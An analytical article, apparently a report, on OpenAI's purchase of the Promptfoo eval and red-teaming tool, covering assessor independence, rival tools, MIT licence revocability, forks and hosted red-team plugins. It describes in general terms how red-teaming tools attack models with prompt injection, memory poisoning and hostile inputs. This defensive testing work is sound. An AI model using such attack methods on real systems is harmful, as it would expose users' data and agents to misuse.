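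Many safety researchers think the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

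Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, shows how quickly an assessor's independence can become unclear. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and may still own part of it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

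Promptfoo's staff are OpenAI employees who work under none of these arrangements, and the promises made in March included no similar safeguards. The assessors need such protections more, because they publish verdicts on OpenAI's models, while Promptfoo leaves its users to judge for themselves. But some of the terms would also suit a tool. If OpenAI published the plugins and corrections it rejected, with its reasons, as Transluce plans to do with refused access, outsiders could see whether those decisions tended to favour GPT.

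## The case for keeping the tool and preparing to leave

Teams that already use Promptfoo have to decide whether to stay before they can know if OpenAI will keep its promises. They could accept the promises for now, keep using the tool, and make sure that leaving would be easy.

Ashley, the Futurum analyst, recommended roughly this in March. He advised companies that use Promptfoo with models from several developers to immediately assess their risk of lock-in, which means having built so much around one supplier that switching is impractical. He didn't tell anyone to leave, but he thinks Promptfoo's users will watch for "the first product decision that tests" OpenAI's promise.

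Ashley also thinks companies that define their own requirements before choosing an agent platform will have more options than those that inherit a supplier's. For example, a bank that has listed the risks it must test for and the records it must keep can check any tool against that list. If it simply files whatever Frontier produces, it will struggle to say what a replacement has to do. Futurum has worked for many technology companies, including ones Ashley discusses, though he owns no shares in them. His advice is sensible for almost any important supplier, so it doesn't depend on a low opinion of OpenAI, but he doesn't estimate how likely trouble is.

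The Next Web called the licence promise "the line to watch", because developers had adopted Promptfoo on the premise that it belonged to their community rather than to any one vendor. A venture-funded company owned Promptfoo from 2024 and was free to sell it, so that premise was never quite true, but the company had no models of its own to promote.

### How developers, analysts and rivals reacted

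The Hacker News discussion was small and mostly positive, with 21 points and a handful of comments five hours after the news was posted. One reader called Promptfoo an industry standard and praised the decision to keep it open source. Another, who had used it from the beginning, hoped OpenAI would keep maintaining it. A third asked whether Promptfoo would remain a testing tool or also start blocking forbidden actions by agents in live use, since a test can't stop an attack that nobody thought to include.

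Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have commented publicly on the sale, although engineers at both companies reportedly use Promptfoo. Developers don't seem to have debated it at length on GitHub, Reddit or X either, but Reddit and X are hard to search, so some discussion may have gone unnoticed. This silence is weak evidence that users are content, since nearly all of them said nothing either way.

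In CSO Online's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to strengthen AI agent security testing* (2026), Sakshi Grover of the research firm IDC described the attacks companies fear, such as AI-written phishing and prompt injection. In the same article, Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called red-teaming, governance and evaluation tools "the new table stakes", meaning the minimum companies now expect. Their comments support OpenAI's argument that businesses want this kind of testing, but the analysts didn't discuss who should own the testing tools.

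Makers of competing tools said more about ownership. Rashed, in *Why I built a neutral LLM eval framework after Promptfoo joined OpenAI*, wrote that the sale wasn't "inherently bad" but created a conflict of interest. He released his own tool, Rubric, under the MIT licence and promised that it would be "open source forever", which is no more enforceable than OpenAI's promise. His comparison table lists Promptfoo as having no local dashboard, although `promptfoo view` opens one in the browser.

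Other comparisons are closer to advertising. Nebula's *Top 5 AI Agent Eval Tools After Promptfoo's Exit* announced that "Promptfoo Is Gone" when anyone could still install it. The post also mentions Nebula's own agent platform. It gives the purchase price as $86 million, but that was Promptfoo's valuation in July 2025, and OpenAI never disclosed what it paid. FutureAGI's *Promptfoo Alternatives in 2026* compares six products and puts FutureAGI first. Such lists are useful for finding tools, but not for judging them.

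Langfuse has published a guide to leaving Promptfoo. According to the guide, teams typically outgrow Promptfoo because their test results are kept separate from the records of their live application. Langfuse still calls Promptfoo "a reasonable choice" for teams that don't mind this, and recommends keeping it for red teaming. Langfuse has little reason to flatter a competitor, so its praise is better evidence of the tool's strengths than OpenAI's marketing.

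### Who owns the alternatives

Promptfoo combines ordinary evals with red teaming, and few alternatives do both well. PyRIT and garak are mainly red-teaming tools, while Inspect, DeepEval and Langfuse are mainly for evals.

garak sends a model attacks from a library and passes the replies to detectors, which look for failures such as leaked data. Cankurt, in *Garak*, counted more than 50 groups of attacks and 28 types of detector. It can test models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as models on the user's own machine. On NVIDIA's *garak* website, the company says that its staff and outside contributors both update the tool. Other companies recommend it too: the software company Red Hat published a tutorial in September 2026 (Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*).

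Microsoft released PyRIT to help security staff and engineers find risks in generative AI. Microsoft's own red team has used it on more than 100 products, according to *PyRIT Valuta*, an assessment by the technology consultancy Rubinlake. Rubinlake warns that PyRIT is a toolkit for specialists, who have to choose the goals of each attack and how to score it. Promptfoo's plugins handle much of this for the user. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its own hands-on assessment, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, which covers threats such as planting false information in an agent's memory.

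The UK's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a Python framework for evals. UK AISI's *Model Providers* lists built-in support for nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gives an example of the upkeep this requires. In October 2026, a new version of Anthropic's interface began rejecting three settings that control how random Claude's answers are. Inspect now omits those settings and warns the user. An unmaintained tool would keep sending them and get errors.

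DeepEval lets Python programmers write evals in the same style as their other software tests. It belongs to Confident AI, a San Francisco startup that also makes a red-teaming tool called DeepTeam. YesPress' *Confident AI wants to be the Pytest for large language models* (2026) puts DeepEval's downloads at more than 8 million a month, about 100 times Rubinlake's figure for PyRIT. But download counts include automatic installs, so a few test suites that run often can inflate them.

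Langfuse records each step an application takes in live use and lets teams run evals on those records. The database company ClickHouse bought it in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Database maker ClickHouse raises $400M, acquires AI observability startup Langfuse* (2026).

| Tool | Owner | Owner's own language models | Licence | Sign of recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Nemotron | Apache 2.0 | version 0.15.0 out by May 2026 |
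| PyRIT | Microsoft | Phi and MAI | MIT | version 1.1.0 in September 2026 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | none | MIT | handles Anthropic's October 2026 change |
| DeepEval | Confident AI | none | Apache 2.0 | over 8 million monthly downloads in July 2026 |
| Langfuse | ClickHouse | none | MIT for core features | Promptfoo guide checked in July 2026 |

Apache 2.0 is another permissive licence, with added terms on patents. All five tools therefore give users much the same freedom as Promptfoo, so a team worried about neutrality has to look at the tools' owners rather than their licences.

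Microsoft's PyRIT is an odd choice for a team leaving Promptfoo to avoid OpenAI. Microsoft develops its own models, and it held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It also uses PyRIT's attacks in a red-teaming service on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and OpenAI plans something similar with Promptfoo and Frontier. But Foundry customers can run both GPT and Claude, so Microsoft has less reason than OpenAI to favour one of them.

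NVIDIA mainly sells chips, but it also publishes the Nemotron models and has a growing interest in where companies get their models. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia releases AI safety software it says could have stopped Hugging Face*, reported that NVIDIA had paid $13 billion for Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. NVIDIA could gain if companies ran those models on its chips instead of renting GPT from OpenAI. Nobody appears to have shown that this interest affects garak's tests, or that OpenAI's interests affect Promptfoo's.

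The other three owners sell no models, but each brings a different risk. The AI Security Institute depends on government funding, and on model developers for early access to the systems it tests. Confident AI, which makes DeepEval, has seven or eight staff and raised a seed round of $2.2 million, according to YesPress. Promptfoo had 23 staff and more than ten times as much funding when OpenAI bought it, so a model developer could easily buy Confident AI too.

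ClickHouse has already acquired Langfuse, whose founders made promises similar to those of Webster and D'Angelo. Clemens, Marc and Max (2026), in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*, told users that the tool would stay open source and that "there are no planned changes to licensing". ClickHouse limited its statement about the MIT licence to "core features". As written, these promises are weaker than OpenAI's pledge to keep Promptfoo's current licence. But Langfuse stores its data in ClickHouse's database, so ClickHouse profits when people use Langfuse, whether they are testing GPT or Claude.

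Using a second tool with a different owner may therefore be more useful than searching for a perfectly neutral one. If Promptfoo and garak both find that an agent leaks customer records, OpenAI's interests can't easily explain the result. But agreement is weaker evidence when the tools share attacks. Version 1.0 of PyRIT borrowed some of its techniques from garak, so those two could miss the same fault for the same reason.

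### What a test suite keeps when it moves

Langfuse's guide shows how much of a Promptfoo suite can be moved to Langfuse. For the riddle file described earlier, a short script would copy the riddle and the reference answer "towel", and the prompt would need no changes because both tools mark blanks with double braces. The user would still have to write a few lines of code to check for "towel", set up a new grader for the written standard, and write a loop to run the three models that Promptfoo runs automatically.

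| Part of the Promptfoo suite | What happens in Langfuse |
|---|---|
| Test inputs and reference answers | a script copies them |
| Prompts, model names and settings | the user copies them across |
| Fixed checks | the user rewrites them as short functions |
| Model-graded checks | the user sets up a new grader and validates it |
| Weights and pass marks for single assertions | the user calculates combined scores separately |
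| Limits on time and cost | Langfuse records both but doesn't pass or fail an answer on them |
| Red-team tests | no equivalent |
| Old results | the user archives them and starts a new baseline |

In Promptfoo's comparison of three models, Gemini sometimes failed because it took longer than five seconds. A user who moved to Langfuse would see the same delay on a chart, but it would no longer count as a failure.

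Users who copied the guide's sample code without checking it could also weaken their tests. The code that replaces the "towel" check accepts any answer when a test case has no reference answer, because it then looks for an empty piece of text, which every answer contains. If the import lost the word "towel", any answer to the riddle would pass. Langfuse's checklist does tell users to confirm that the reference answers have arrived.

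Langfuse's sample code for blocking faulty changes is also looser than Promptfoo's rule. Promptfoo signals a failure when any test case fails, which can stop a developer from merging a change. Langfuse's sample blocks the change only if fewer than 90% of the fixed checks pass, and it ignores the grader's scores. With 100 test cases, ten could fail the fixed check without blocking the change. Users who notice the 90% threshold can raise it by changing one number.

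The grader needs the most care. Langfuse's sample uses GPT-4.1 with a new set of instructions, so a team that left Promptfoo to avoid OpenAI could still have an OpenAI model grading its answers. OpenAI also warns people moving from its old Evals product to Promptfoo that scores for similarity in meaning may differ between the two, so a pass mark of 0.8 in one might be too strict or too lenient in the other.

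A team can check a new grader by giving it the same saved answers that the old one marked. Fresh answers would confuse the comparison, because models often answer the same question differently each time. Similar totals can hide disagreements between the graders. For example, the old grader might pass 170 of 200 answers and the new one 162, a difference of eight. If the new grader failed 15 answers that the old one passed, and passed seven that the old one failed, they would disagree on 22, or 11%. Someone would then have to read those 22 answers and decide which grader was right.

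### Lessons from OpenAI's closed Evals service

OpenAI's customers recently had to make a similar move in the other direction, when OpenAI closed Evals and sent them to Promptfoo. A user on OpenAI's forum (cboisen, in *Deprecation notice*) looked for a button that would export a test suite in a form Promptfoo could run, but found only a file of past results. Another user explained that such a file doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the test, and that some types of eval couldn't be exported in runnable form. OpenAI's migration guide now describes how to rebuild evals by hand.

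The timetable left limited room for delay, because OpenAI's *Working with evals* scheduled existing evals to become read-only on 31 October, a month before the shutdown.

Promptfoo users' prompts, test cases and assertions are already in files they control, and the MIT licence lets them keep running their current version. Red teaming, the part of the tool that most worries critics, is the hardest to replace because it relies on attacks and servers that Promptfoo supplies.

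### Preparing without leaving

Most of the preparation for ordinary evals takes little work. A team can name its grader in the test file, which also protects the team if Promptfoo changes the default grader. It can keep its test cases in a spreadsheet file, which Langfuse's import script can read, and save raw answers for checking a future grader. It can also store its prompts in Langfuse and still test them with Promptfoo, which can fetch them from there. Langfuse says most teams run both tools for a while when they switch.

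Whether preparing to leave is worth the effort depends on how likely the team is to leave. Suppose a sudden move would take 20 working days, and three days of preparation would cut that to eight. The team spends those three days even if it stays, and preparation shortens the move by 12 days if it leaves, so preparing breaks even when the chance of leaving is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. A team that trusts OpenAI might estimate a lower chance and do only the steps that are useful anyway, such as naming the grader. A team with thousands of test cases would save more time by preparing, so it could justify the work at a lower probability.

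Moving too early also has drawbacks. Version 1.0 of PyRIT, released in July 2026, renamed many of its basic parts and changed how it stores results. A team that had switched to PyRIT in March would have had to convert its work twice.

For red teaming, a team can save the hostile inputs from past runs and send them to its application through another tool. This works for single messages, but less well for attacks that Promptfoo adapts to each reply. A changed application will reply differently, so the saved follow-up may no longer make sense. Old inputs also can't cover new kinds of attack.

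Rubinlake suggests running PyRIT on one application before release and comparing its findings with those from garak and manual testing. It would count the trial as a success if PyRIT found new faults that the team could reproduce, raised few enough false alarms for staff to review, and had a known cost per run. A team could add Promptfoo to the same comparison. If either tool kept finding serious faults that Promptfoo missed, the team would have a reason to switch regardless of who owned Promptfoo.

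## What the MIT licence secures and what it leaves to the owner

The MIT licence gives a team that stays with Promptfoo legal rights to every version released so far, and OpenAI would find those rights very hard to withdraw. But OpenAI can release later versions on different terms, build closed products from the same code, or stop working on the public program.

### The terms

The first paragraph of the standard MIT licence text (Open Source Initiative, *The MIT License*) gives "any person obtaining a copy" free permission to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software, regardless of who they work for. Anthropic could therefore sell a product built on Promptfoo's code, even one that competes with Promptfoo's paid platform.

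In *The MIT License, Line by Line*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2016) considers "to deal in the Software without restriction" the most important phrase for users. It is so broad that an owner would struggle to argue that the licence excludes a particular use. He also explains that the word "hereby" makes the text a licence in itself, not just a promise to grant one. A developer who downloads Promptfoo therefore needs no signature or reply from OpenAI.

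The main condition, in the licence's second paragraph, is that anyone who passes on the software or a substantial part of it must include the copyright notice and the licence text. A company that puts Promptfoo's scoring code into its own closed product can meet this condition with a page of notices, and it doesn't have to publish its changes.

The last paragraph is a disclaimer that provides the software "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for damage. If Promptfoo passed a bank's agent that later leaked customer records, the bank could not expect compensation under the licence, although a paying customer might have a separate contract with better terms. The disclaimer also covers accuracy, so users have no claim against OpenAI under the licence if a test is unfair to Claude.

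The MIT licence doesn't mention patents or trademarks. Mitchell thinks words such as "use" suggest, though not clearly, permission to use the owner's patents. Apache 2.0, the licence of garak and DeepEval, deals with both explicitly.

### Whether OpenAI could take the licence back

The MIT licence has no end date, but it lacks the word "irrevocable", which Apache 2.0 includes. Some people conclude that an owner could cancel it. *Licenses and revocability, in a paragraph or less* (Raymond, 2018) quotes a pseudonymous poster on the Linux kernel mailing list who wrote that most courts treat licences like this as "revocable at will".

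Mitchell (2023), in *Two Kinds of "Relicensing"*, accepts that general rule but argues that it rarely applies to open-source software, because these licences nearly always form part of a contract. Each side gives something in a contract, and neither can cancel it just because it has changed its mind. The argument's weak point is that users pay nothing, although they do accept the notice condition and the disclaimer. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a developer could enforce the conditions of a free licence. The judges wrote that open-source licensing can bring economic benefits even when no money changes hands.

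Users might also rely on estoppel, a rule that can stop people from going back on an assurance that others have reasonably acted on. A bank that built its tests around Promptfoo after reading the MIT notice would have a good argument. Mitchell (2022), in *Switching Open Software Terms*, warns that such rules are general and depend on the facts, but he and the colleagues he has consulted consider revocation "dubious and difficult at best".

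Revocation would also be hard in practice. By June 2026 developers had made 1,947 copies of Promptfoo's repository on GitHub, according to ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source projects. Each copy carries the MIT notice, and people who find a copy can reasonably believe the notice. Mitchell wonders whether withdrawal is becoming easier as more developers get their software from a few central registries. But npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, normally stops owners from deleting widely used packages.

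OpenAI has its own reasons not to try to revoke the licence. Outside contributors wrote part of Promptfoo and license their parts themselves, so a ruling that MIT licences are revocable would let them withdraw their code from OpenAI. It would also put at risk OpenAI's use of the many other MIT-licensed programs that it, like any large software company, depends on.

OpenAI could easily remove the remaining doubt about revocation by publishing Promptfoo's next version under Apache 2.0. In August 2025 somebody proposed an "Irrevocable MIT License" to the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open-source licences. The lawyer McCoy Smith (2025), in *License Review Submission*, replied that making a licence irrevocable "is fine" and that Apache 2.0 already does it. The draft also barred owners from ever relicensing the versions it covered, but another participant on the License-review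 mailing list doubted that a licence could do that. Even if OpenAI adopted Apache 2.0 for the next version, it would still be free to choose other terms for the version after that.

### If OpenAI changed the licence

Relicensing usually means publishing later versions under different terms. Mitchell points out that no common open-source licence contains a promise to keep working on a project, let alone on the same terms. The MIT licence therefore sets conditions for people who receive Promptfoo's code, but it doesn't require OpenAI to release later versions under the same licence, or at all.

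Suppose OpenAI publishes one more version under the MIT licence, version N, and then changes the terms. The dates here are invented.

| Date | What happens | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | OpenAI publishes version N under the MIT licence | use, change, sell or fork it |
| 1 April 2027 | OpenAI publishes version N+1 under terms that ban competing products | keep version N, or accept the new terms to get N+1 |
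| 15 April 2027 | outside developers publish a fork of version N under a new name | switch to the fork and keep MIT terms |
| 1 June 2027 | Anthropic changes its interface, and OpenAI updates its own version | wait for the fork's developers to write their own update |

The new terms apply only to the work that OpenAI added after version N. In June the fork's developers might be able to read OpenAI's update, but they could not copy it without accepting the new terms. OpenAI could copy the fork's additions if they were published under the MIT licence. The MIT licence allows the fork's developers to prevent this by publishing their additions under a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms.

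Some users would move to the new terms without noticing. For people who don't want to install the program, Promptfoo suggests the command `npx promptfoo@latest`, which always fetches the newest official version. In the example, it would start fetching version N+1 on 1 April. A team that specified version N by number would stay on MIT terms until somebody changed the number.

Version N would remain legal to use but gradually become less useful. Mitchell observes that a licence change takes fuller effect as old versions accumulate bugs, security holes and compatibility problems. A testing tool probably becomes outdated faster than most software, because its users want to test new models and new kinds of attack. Version N's connection to Claude might fail within months, even though the check for the word "towel" would still work in ten years.

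OpenAI could also weaken the public tool without changing the licence. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) covers 105 open-source data and AI projects and lists 29 harmful changes between 2018 and May 2026, such as restrictive new licences and the removal of free features. Thirteen of these involved no licence change. For example, Mem0, a memory tool for AI agents, removed support for graph databases from its open-source version in April 2026 and moved its graph dashboards to a hosted platform, while the open-source code kept its Apache licence.

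OpenAI could do something similar by adding new red-team features only to Frontier, without breaking its pledge about the current licence. This is more likely than a licence change, because it would attract less attention and steer customers towards a product that OpenAI sells. Dmitrenko counts an acquisition as harmful if the open-source version shrinks within 18 months. For Promptfoo, that period ends in September 2027.

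### Code from outside contributors

People who contribute to Promptfoo keep the copyright in what they write, unless it belongs to their employer. Under GitHub's terms of service, anyone who adds code to a repository with a licence notice licenses that code on the same terms. A contributor licence agreement, which some companies ask contributors to sign, can override this rule and give the company wider rights.

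Promptfoo doesn't seem to use a contributor agreement. Its contribution guide describes the project as MIT-licensed and has no requirement for contributors to sign anything. The June index from ecosyste.ms also lists an MIT licence file and no contributor agreement. Some open-core companies keep paid features in a folder with its own commercial licence, which an index of standard files could miss, but neither Promptfoo's README nor its guide mentions such a folder. A copy of Promptfoo from January 2025, before the sale, already had the MIT licence.

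OpenAI therefore receives outside code on the same terms as everybody else, and those terms let it use the code in closed products. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic writes a better test for leaked customer records and Promptfoo accepts it. OpenAI could copy the test into Frontier, charge for it and keep any improvements secret, without asking or paying the engineer. It would have to include the notice if it gave customers a copy of the code, but probably not if the test ran only on its own servers. Anthropic could do the same with anything OpenAI adds to the public version.

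A copyleft licence would restrict OpenAI more than the MIT licence does. If Promptfoo had used the GNU General Public License (GPL) and never collected wider rights from contributors, OpenAI could not distribute a closed version containing their code without permission from each of them. Promptfoo has more than 200 contributors, so OpenAI might find it easier to rewrite their code than to trace them all.

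Even under the GPL, OpenAI could run a changed version of Promptfoo inside Frontier without publishing the changes, because the licence's main duties begin when somebody distributes a copy. The Affero version (AGPL) also requires anyone who modifies a program to offer the source to people who use it over a network.

Copyleft also gives less protection if one company owns all the code or collects full rights from contributors, since that company can still change the terms. Dmitrenko found that who controlled a project mattered far more than its type of licence. Among projects controlled by a single company, about 39% of those with permissive licences and 40% of those with copyleft had harmful changes.

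GitHub's rule leaves some doubt about ownership. Mitchell (2017), in *Against Legislating the Nonobvious*, objected that the rule assumes legal knowledge that many GitHub users lack. An employer usually owns the code its staff write at work, so an engineer might contribute a fix without the right to license it. OpenAI and the maintainers of any fork would share that risk, which probably affects few lines of Promptfoo.

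### What a fork would have to replace

Promptfoo keeps its code, examples, documentation and the tests of its own software in one repository, so anyone who forks it could copy all of them, along with the record of past changes.

The MIT licence does not grant trademark rights, so a fork that called itself Promptfoo or used Promptfoo's logo would risk a trademark claim. The fork's developers could still say that it was based on Promptfoo's code.

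A fork would also need its own entries in the package registries, because it would have no access to Promptfoo's entries on npm, Homebrew and pip, which are common ways to install software. An April 2026 copy of the npm entry shows about 228,000 downloads a week and lists five maintainer accounts. Teams would continue to receive OpenAI's version until they changed the package name on developers' machines and in any automated checks.

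If someone forked Promptfoo, OpenAI would keep the people and servers behind the official version. The fork would need its own maintainers to review contributions, fix security holes and keep more than 60 provider connections working. It would also have to replace Promptfoo's hosted services or do without them, which matters most for red teaming.

A fork's maintainers could decide which models to support. Promptfoo's guide sets conditions for adding a provider, such as an identifiable owner and clear rules on data. Promptfoo's maintainers can still decline a provider that meets these conditions, or remove one that stops meeting them. If they ever treated a competitor of OpenAI unfairly, a fork could restore support for it.

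### Terraform and Redis

Two recent forks, one of Terraform and one of Redis, show what it takes to compete with the original. Engineers use Terraform to set up servers and other cloud services from text files. In August 2023 its maker, HashiCorp, moved it from an open-source licence to the Business Source License, which lets most people continue using the program but bars competing products. Each version becomes open source after four years. Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory for speed. In March 2024 the company behind it replaced its permissive licence with a choice of two licences that restrict competing cloud services.

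Each change led to a fork within about two weeks. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, compared each project's contributors before and after the fork. The contributor counts below include only people who made at least five changes.

| | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before | Mozilla Public License 2.0 | BSD, a permissive licence like MIT |
| Date of change | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
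| Date of fork | 25 August 2023 | 28 March 2024 |
| Fork's licence | Mozilla Public License 2.0 | BSD |
| Fork's backers | Spacelift, Env0, Scalr, Harness, Gruntwork | Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| Fork's early contributors | 31 people from 11 organisations in a year | 29 people from 10 companies in six months |
| Contributors who had worked on the original | none | 18 |
| The original since then | IBM bought HashiCorp in February 2025 | added the AGPL in May 2025, so open source again |

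OpenTofu's developers knew little of Terraform's code at first, because HashiCorp's staff had written nearly all of it. They succeeded partly because several of the companies behind the fork sold services based on Terraform and had a lot to lose. Its five main backers wanted to fund 19 full-time developers for at least five years, according to heise online's *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status*. Spacelift's employees wrote more than half of the code added in the first year.

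In 2024, HashiCorp sent OpenTofu a legal demand alleging that it had copied code written after the licence change, from the restricted version of Terraform. OpenTofu denied this in a reply published on 11 April. A Promptfoo fork could face the same accusation if it added a feature soon after OpenAI did, so its developers would need to record how they wrote their version.

The fork has lasted. OpenTofu released version 1.11 in December 2025, and The Stack quotes a Spacelift employee who put its ecosystem at over 3,900 providers (connections to cloud services). Fidelity Investments has described moving from Terraform to OpenTofu. The two tools together manage 4 million of Fidelity's cloud resources, according to a personal blog, TurboGeek's *OpenTofu vs Terraform in 2026*. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, accepted OpenTofu at its entry level in April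 2025. In March 2026, it described the project as having moved beyond early adoption towards production maturity and long-term sustainability (CNCF, 2026).

Valkey had an easier start because outsiders already did much of the work on Redis. In the year before the licence change, 12 regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the changes to the code, while six Redis employees made 28%. Foster found that none of those outsiders contributed regularly to Redis in the six months after the licence changed. Many moved to Valkey with their employers' support.

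By October 2025 Valkey was 20–25% more resource-efficient than Redis at the same throughput, according to *Next Generation Cloud-native In-Memory Stores* (2025). Redis became open source again that year, but Valkey continued as a separate project.

These two successes are not typical. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to restrictive licences since 2018, and found lasting forks of only five. All five resulted from licence changes by Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis.

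A Promptfoo fork would have some of the same advantages, because Anthropic and Google have the means and a motive to support one. But they don't seem to sell services built on Promptfoo, whereas Spacelift sold services built on Terraform and Amazon sold services built on Redis. They could also switch to Inspect, which already tests their models, for less than running a fork would cost. AI coding tools have made programs cheaper to maintain since the Terraform and Redis forks began, though somebody still has to review the code and take responsibility for it.

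A fork for ordinary evals therefore seems realistic if OpenAI suddenly changes the licence and angers many users at once. If OpenAI instead lets the public version fall slowly behind Frontier, enough companies might never decide at the same time to fund a fork.

### Whether anyone could enforce OpenAI's pledge

Redis made a promise much like OpenAI's in a 2018 blog post, which said its open-source project would always remain under the BSD licence. Less than six years later, the company changed the licence. Users responded by forking the project, and nobody seems to have enforced the promise in court.

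A case against OpenAI would also be difficult. Mitchell distinguishes a licence from a promise to give one. Someone who was promised a licence may be able to sue if the promise is broken, but might not get the licence. A court might therefore award money to a Promptfoo user without ordering OpenAI to release the next version of Promptfoo under MIT terms.

Even to win money, the user would probably have to show that OpenAI made a definite promise and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. OpenAI gave no end date, which leaves room to argue about how long it meant to be bound. Users can also keep the old version, so their losses might be small.

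A company that read the pledge in March 2026, chose Promptfoo over another tool because of it and then spent heavily on the integration would have a better claim than one that had used Promptfoo since 2024. A large customer would be safest putting the promise in its own contract with OpenAI, including a right to the source code if the public version closes. Free users have no such contract, so they depend mainly on OpenAI's wish to protect its reputation.

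### Moving Promptfoo to a foundation

OpenAI could make a stronger commitment by giving Promptfoo's name and repository to a neutral foundation. Amazon did this in September 2024, when it transferred OpenSearch, its fork of the search program Elasticsearch, to the Linux Foundation.

Dmitrenko's figures suggest that putting a project under a foundation helps prevent harmful changes. Of 50 projects controlled by a single venture-backed company, 23 (46%) had a harmful change, compared with one of 40 foundation projects without venture funding (2.5%). The sample was not random, and Dmitrenko added two projects partly because they had already had problems. If both were in the first group, leaving them out would lower its rate only to 21 of 48 (44%). The comparison still can't prove that foundations caused the difference, because companies that plan to restrict a program are less likely to give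 it to a foundation.

In April 2025, the company Synadia tried to withdraw the messaging program NATS from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and move it to the Business Source License. The foundation's charter blocked the change, and the two sides settled on 1 May.

Foundations protect users less when one company still does all the development. Linkerd, which manages traffic between parts of an application, belongs to the same foundation, but the company Buoyant employs all its core maintainers. In February 2024 Buoyant stopped publishing free stable releases and offered them only through its commercial product. The source code kept its open-source licence, so the foundation's rules didn't prevent the change.

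Promptfoo could end up like Linkerd if OpenAI gave the project to a foundation but still employed every maintainer. The transfer would protect users better if Anthropic, Google or other companies also paid engineers to work on it and had seats on the body that approved releases. OpenAI would lose sole control of the name, the default settings and the list of supported providers. It could still build all the code into Frontier, because the MIT licence would give it the same rights as everyone else.

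## Which parts run on the owner's servers

The MIT licence covers the code in Promptfoo's public repository, but part of the tool runs on servers owned by Promptfoo, which is now an OpenAI company. An ordinary eval barely uses those servers. A red-team run uses them by default if the user has no OpenAI account. In the free edition, 115 of the 157 red-team plugins depend on them.

### Running, generating and grading

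A red-team run involves running the target, generating the tests and grading the results, according to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*. Promptfoo always runs the target from the user's machine. If the target is Claude, for example, that machine exchanges inputs and answers directly with Anthropic.

Where generation and grading run depends on the user's accounts and settings. If Promptfoo finds no OpenAI key or ChatGPT login it can use, it does both on its own servers. If it finds an OpenAI key, it sends most of this work to OpenAI's models through the user's account. For people signed in to Promptfoo Cloud, the company's hosted platform, this work runs on Promptfoo's servers unless they opt out, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*.

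Promptfoo makes a simpler claim in its README: "LLM evals run 100% locally - your prompts never leave your machine". "Locally" is fair for ordinary evals, since the program that runs them is on the user's machine. But the prompts stay there only if every model under test and every grader is on that machine too. With the riddle file described earlier, the program sends the prompt to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then sends all three answers to OpenAI for grading. Promptfoo's servers receive none of that text. The README's claim is about evals, so it doesn't strictly contradict the use of hosted inference in red teaming, but a reader could easily miss the distinction.

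An ordinary eval can also use hosted inference through SimulatedUser, a feature that simulates a customer talking to the application. Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* (2026) describes SimulatedUser and red teaming as features that send prompts to the company's servers "if you opt-in". In practice, starting a red-team run without an OpenAI key seems to count as opting in.

### Plugins that need hosted inference

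In Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins*, a globe symbol marks each plugin that uses hosted inference in the free edition. Counting the symbols gives these totals:

| Category | Plugins | Need hosted inference | Example of what they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 14 | 8 | endorsing a competitor |
| Compliance and legal | 42 | 38 | discrimination in housing |
| Security and access control | 58 | 43 | unsafe behaviour by coding agents |
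| Trust and safety | 30 | 26 | bias and false medical information |
| Dataset | 11 | 0 | published research test sets |
| Custom | 2 | 0 | the user's own rules |
| Total | 157 | 115 | |

The true total may be 119, because Promptfoo describes its four e-commerce plugins as remote-only on its data-handling page but does not mark them that way in the list.

Nearly all the plugins for harmful content need Promptfoo's servers, as do all those for bias, coding agents, medicine, finance, insurance, pharmacy, telecoms and property. A bank that avoided those servers would lose all 12 financial plugins. It could still test whether its agent reveals personal data, ignores users' access rights or makes commitments it shouldn't. It could also write its own rule, such as never disclosing another customer's balance, and have its chosen model generate tests for that rule.

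Promptfoo has a technical reason for hosting this work. Many commercial models refuse to write hostile inputs, and Promptfoo's *Remote Generation Errors* lists such refusals among the most common reasons a run produces fewer tests than requested. But the company also sells an on-premises edition in which every plugin runs on the customer's infrastructure, so the restriction in the free edition is at least partly a business decision.

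### A bank testing a Claude agent

Suppose a bank builds its customer agent on Claude and tests it with Promptfoo's red-team tools. Anthropic receives the hostile inputs in every case, because it runs the model behind the agent. The table shows what other data leaves the bank.

| Set-up | Promptfoo's servers receive | OpenAI's model service receives | Others receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OpenAI credentials | the agent's purpose, plugin settings, an email address, the hostile inputs, the agent's answers, the grading criteria and telemetry | nothing directly from the bank | nothing more |
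| An OpenAI key | telemetry, plus whatever the remote-only plugins and strategies need | the purpose, inputs, answers and criteria for the remaining tests | nothing more |
| Claude for all generation and grading, with remote generation off | telemetry, or a record that the bank turned it off | nothing | Anthropic also receives the purpose and grading criteria |
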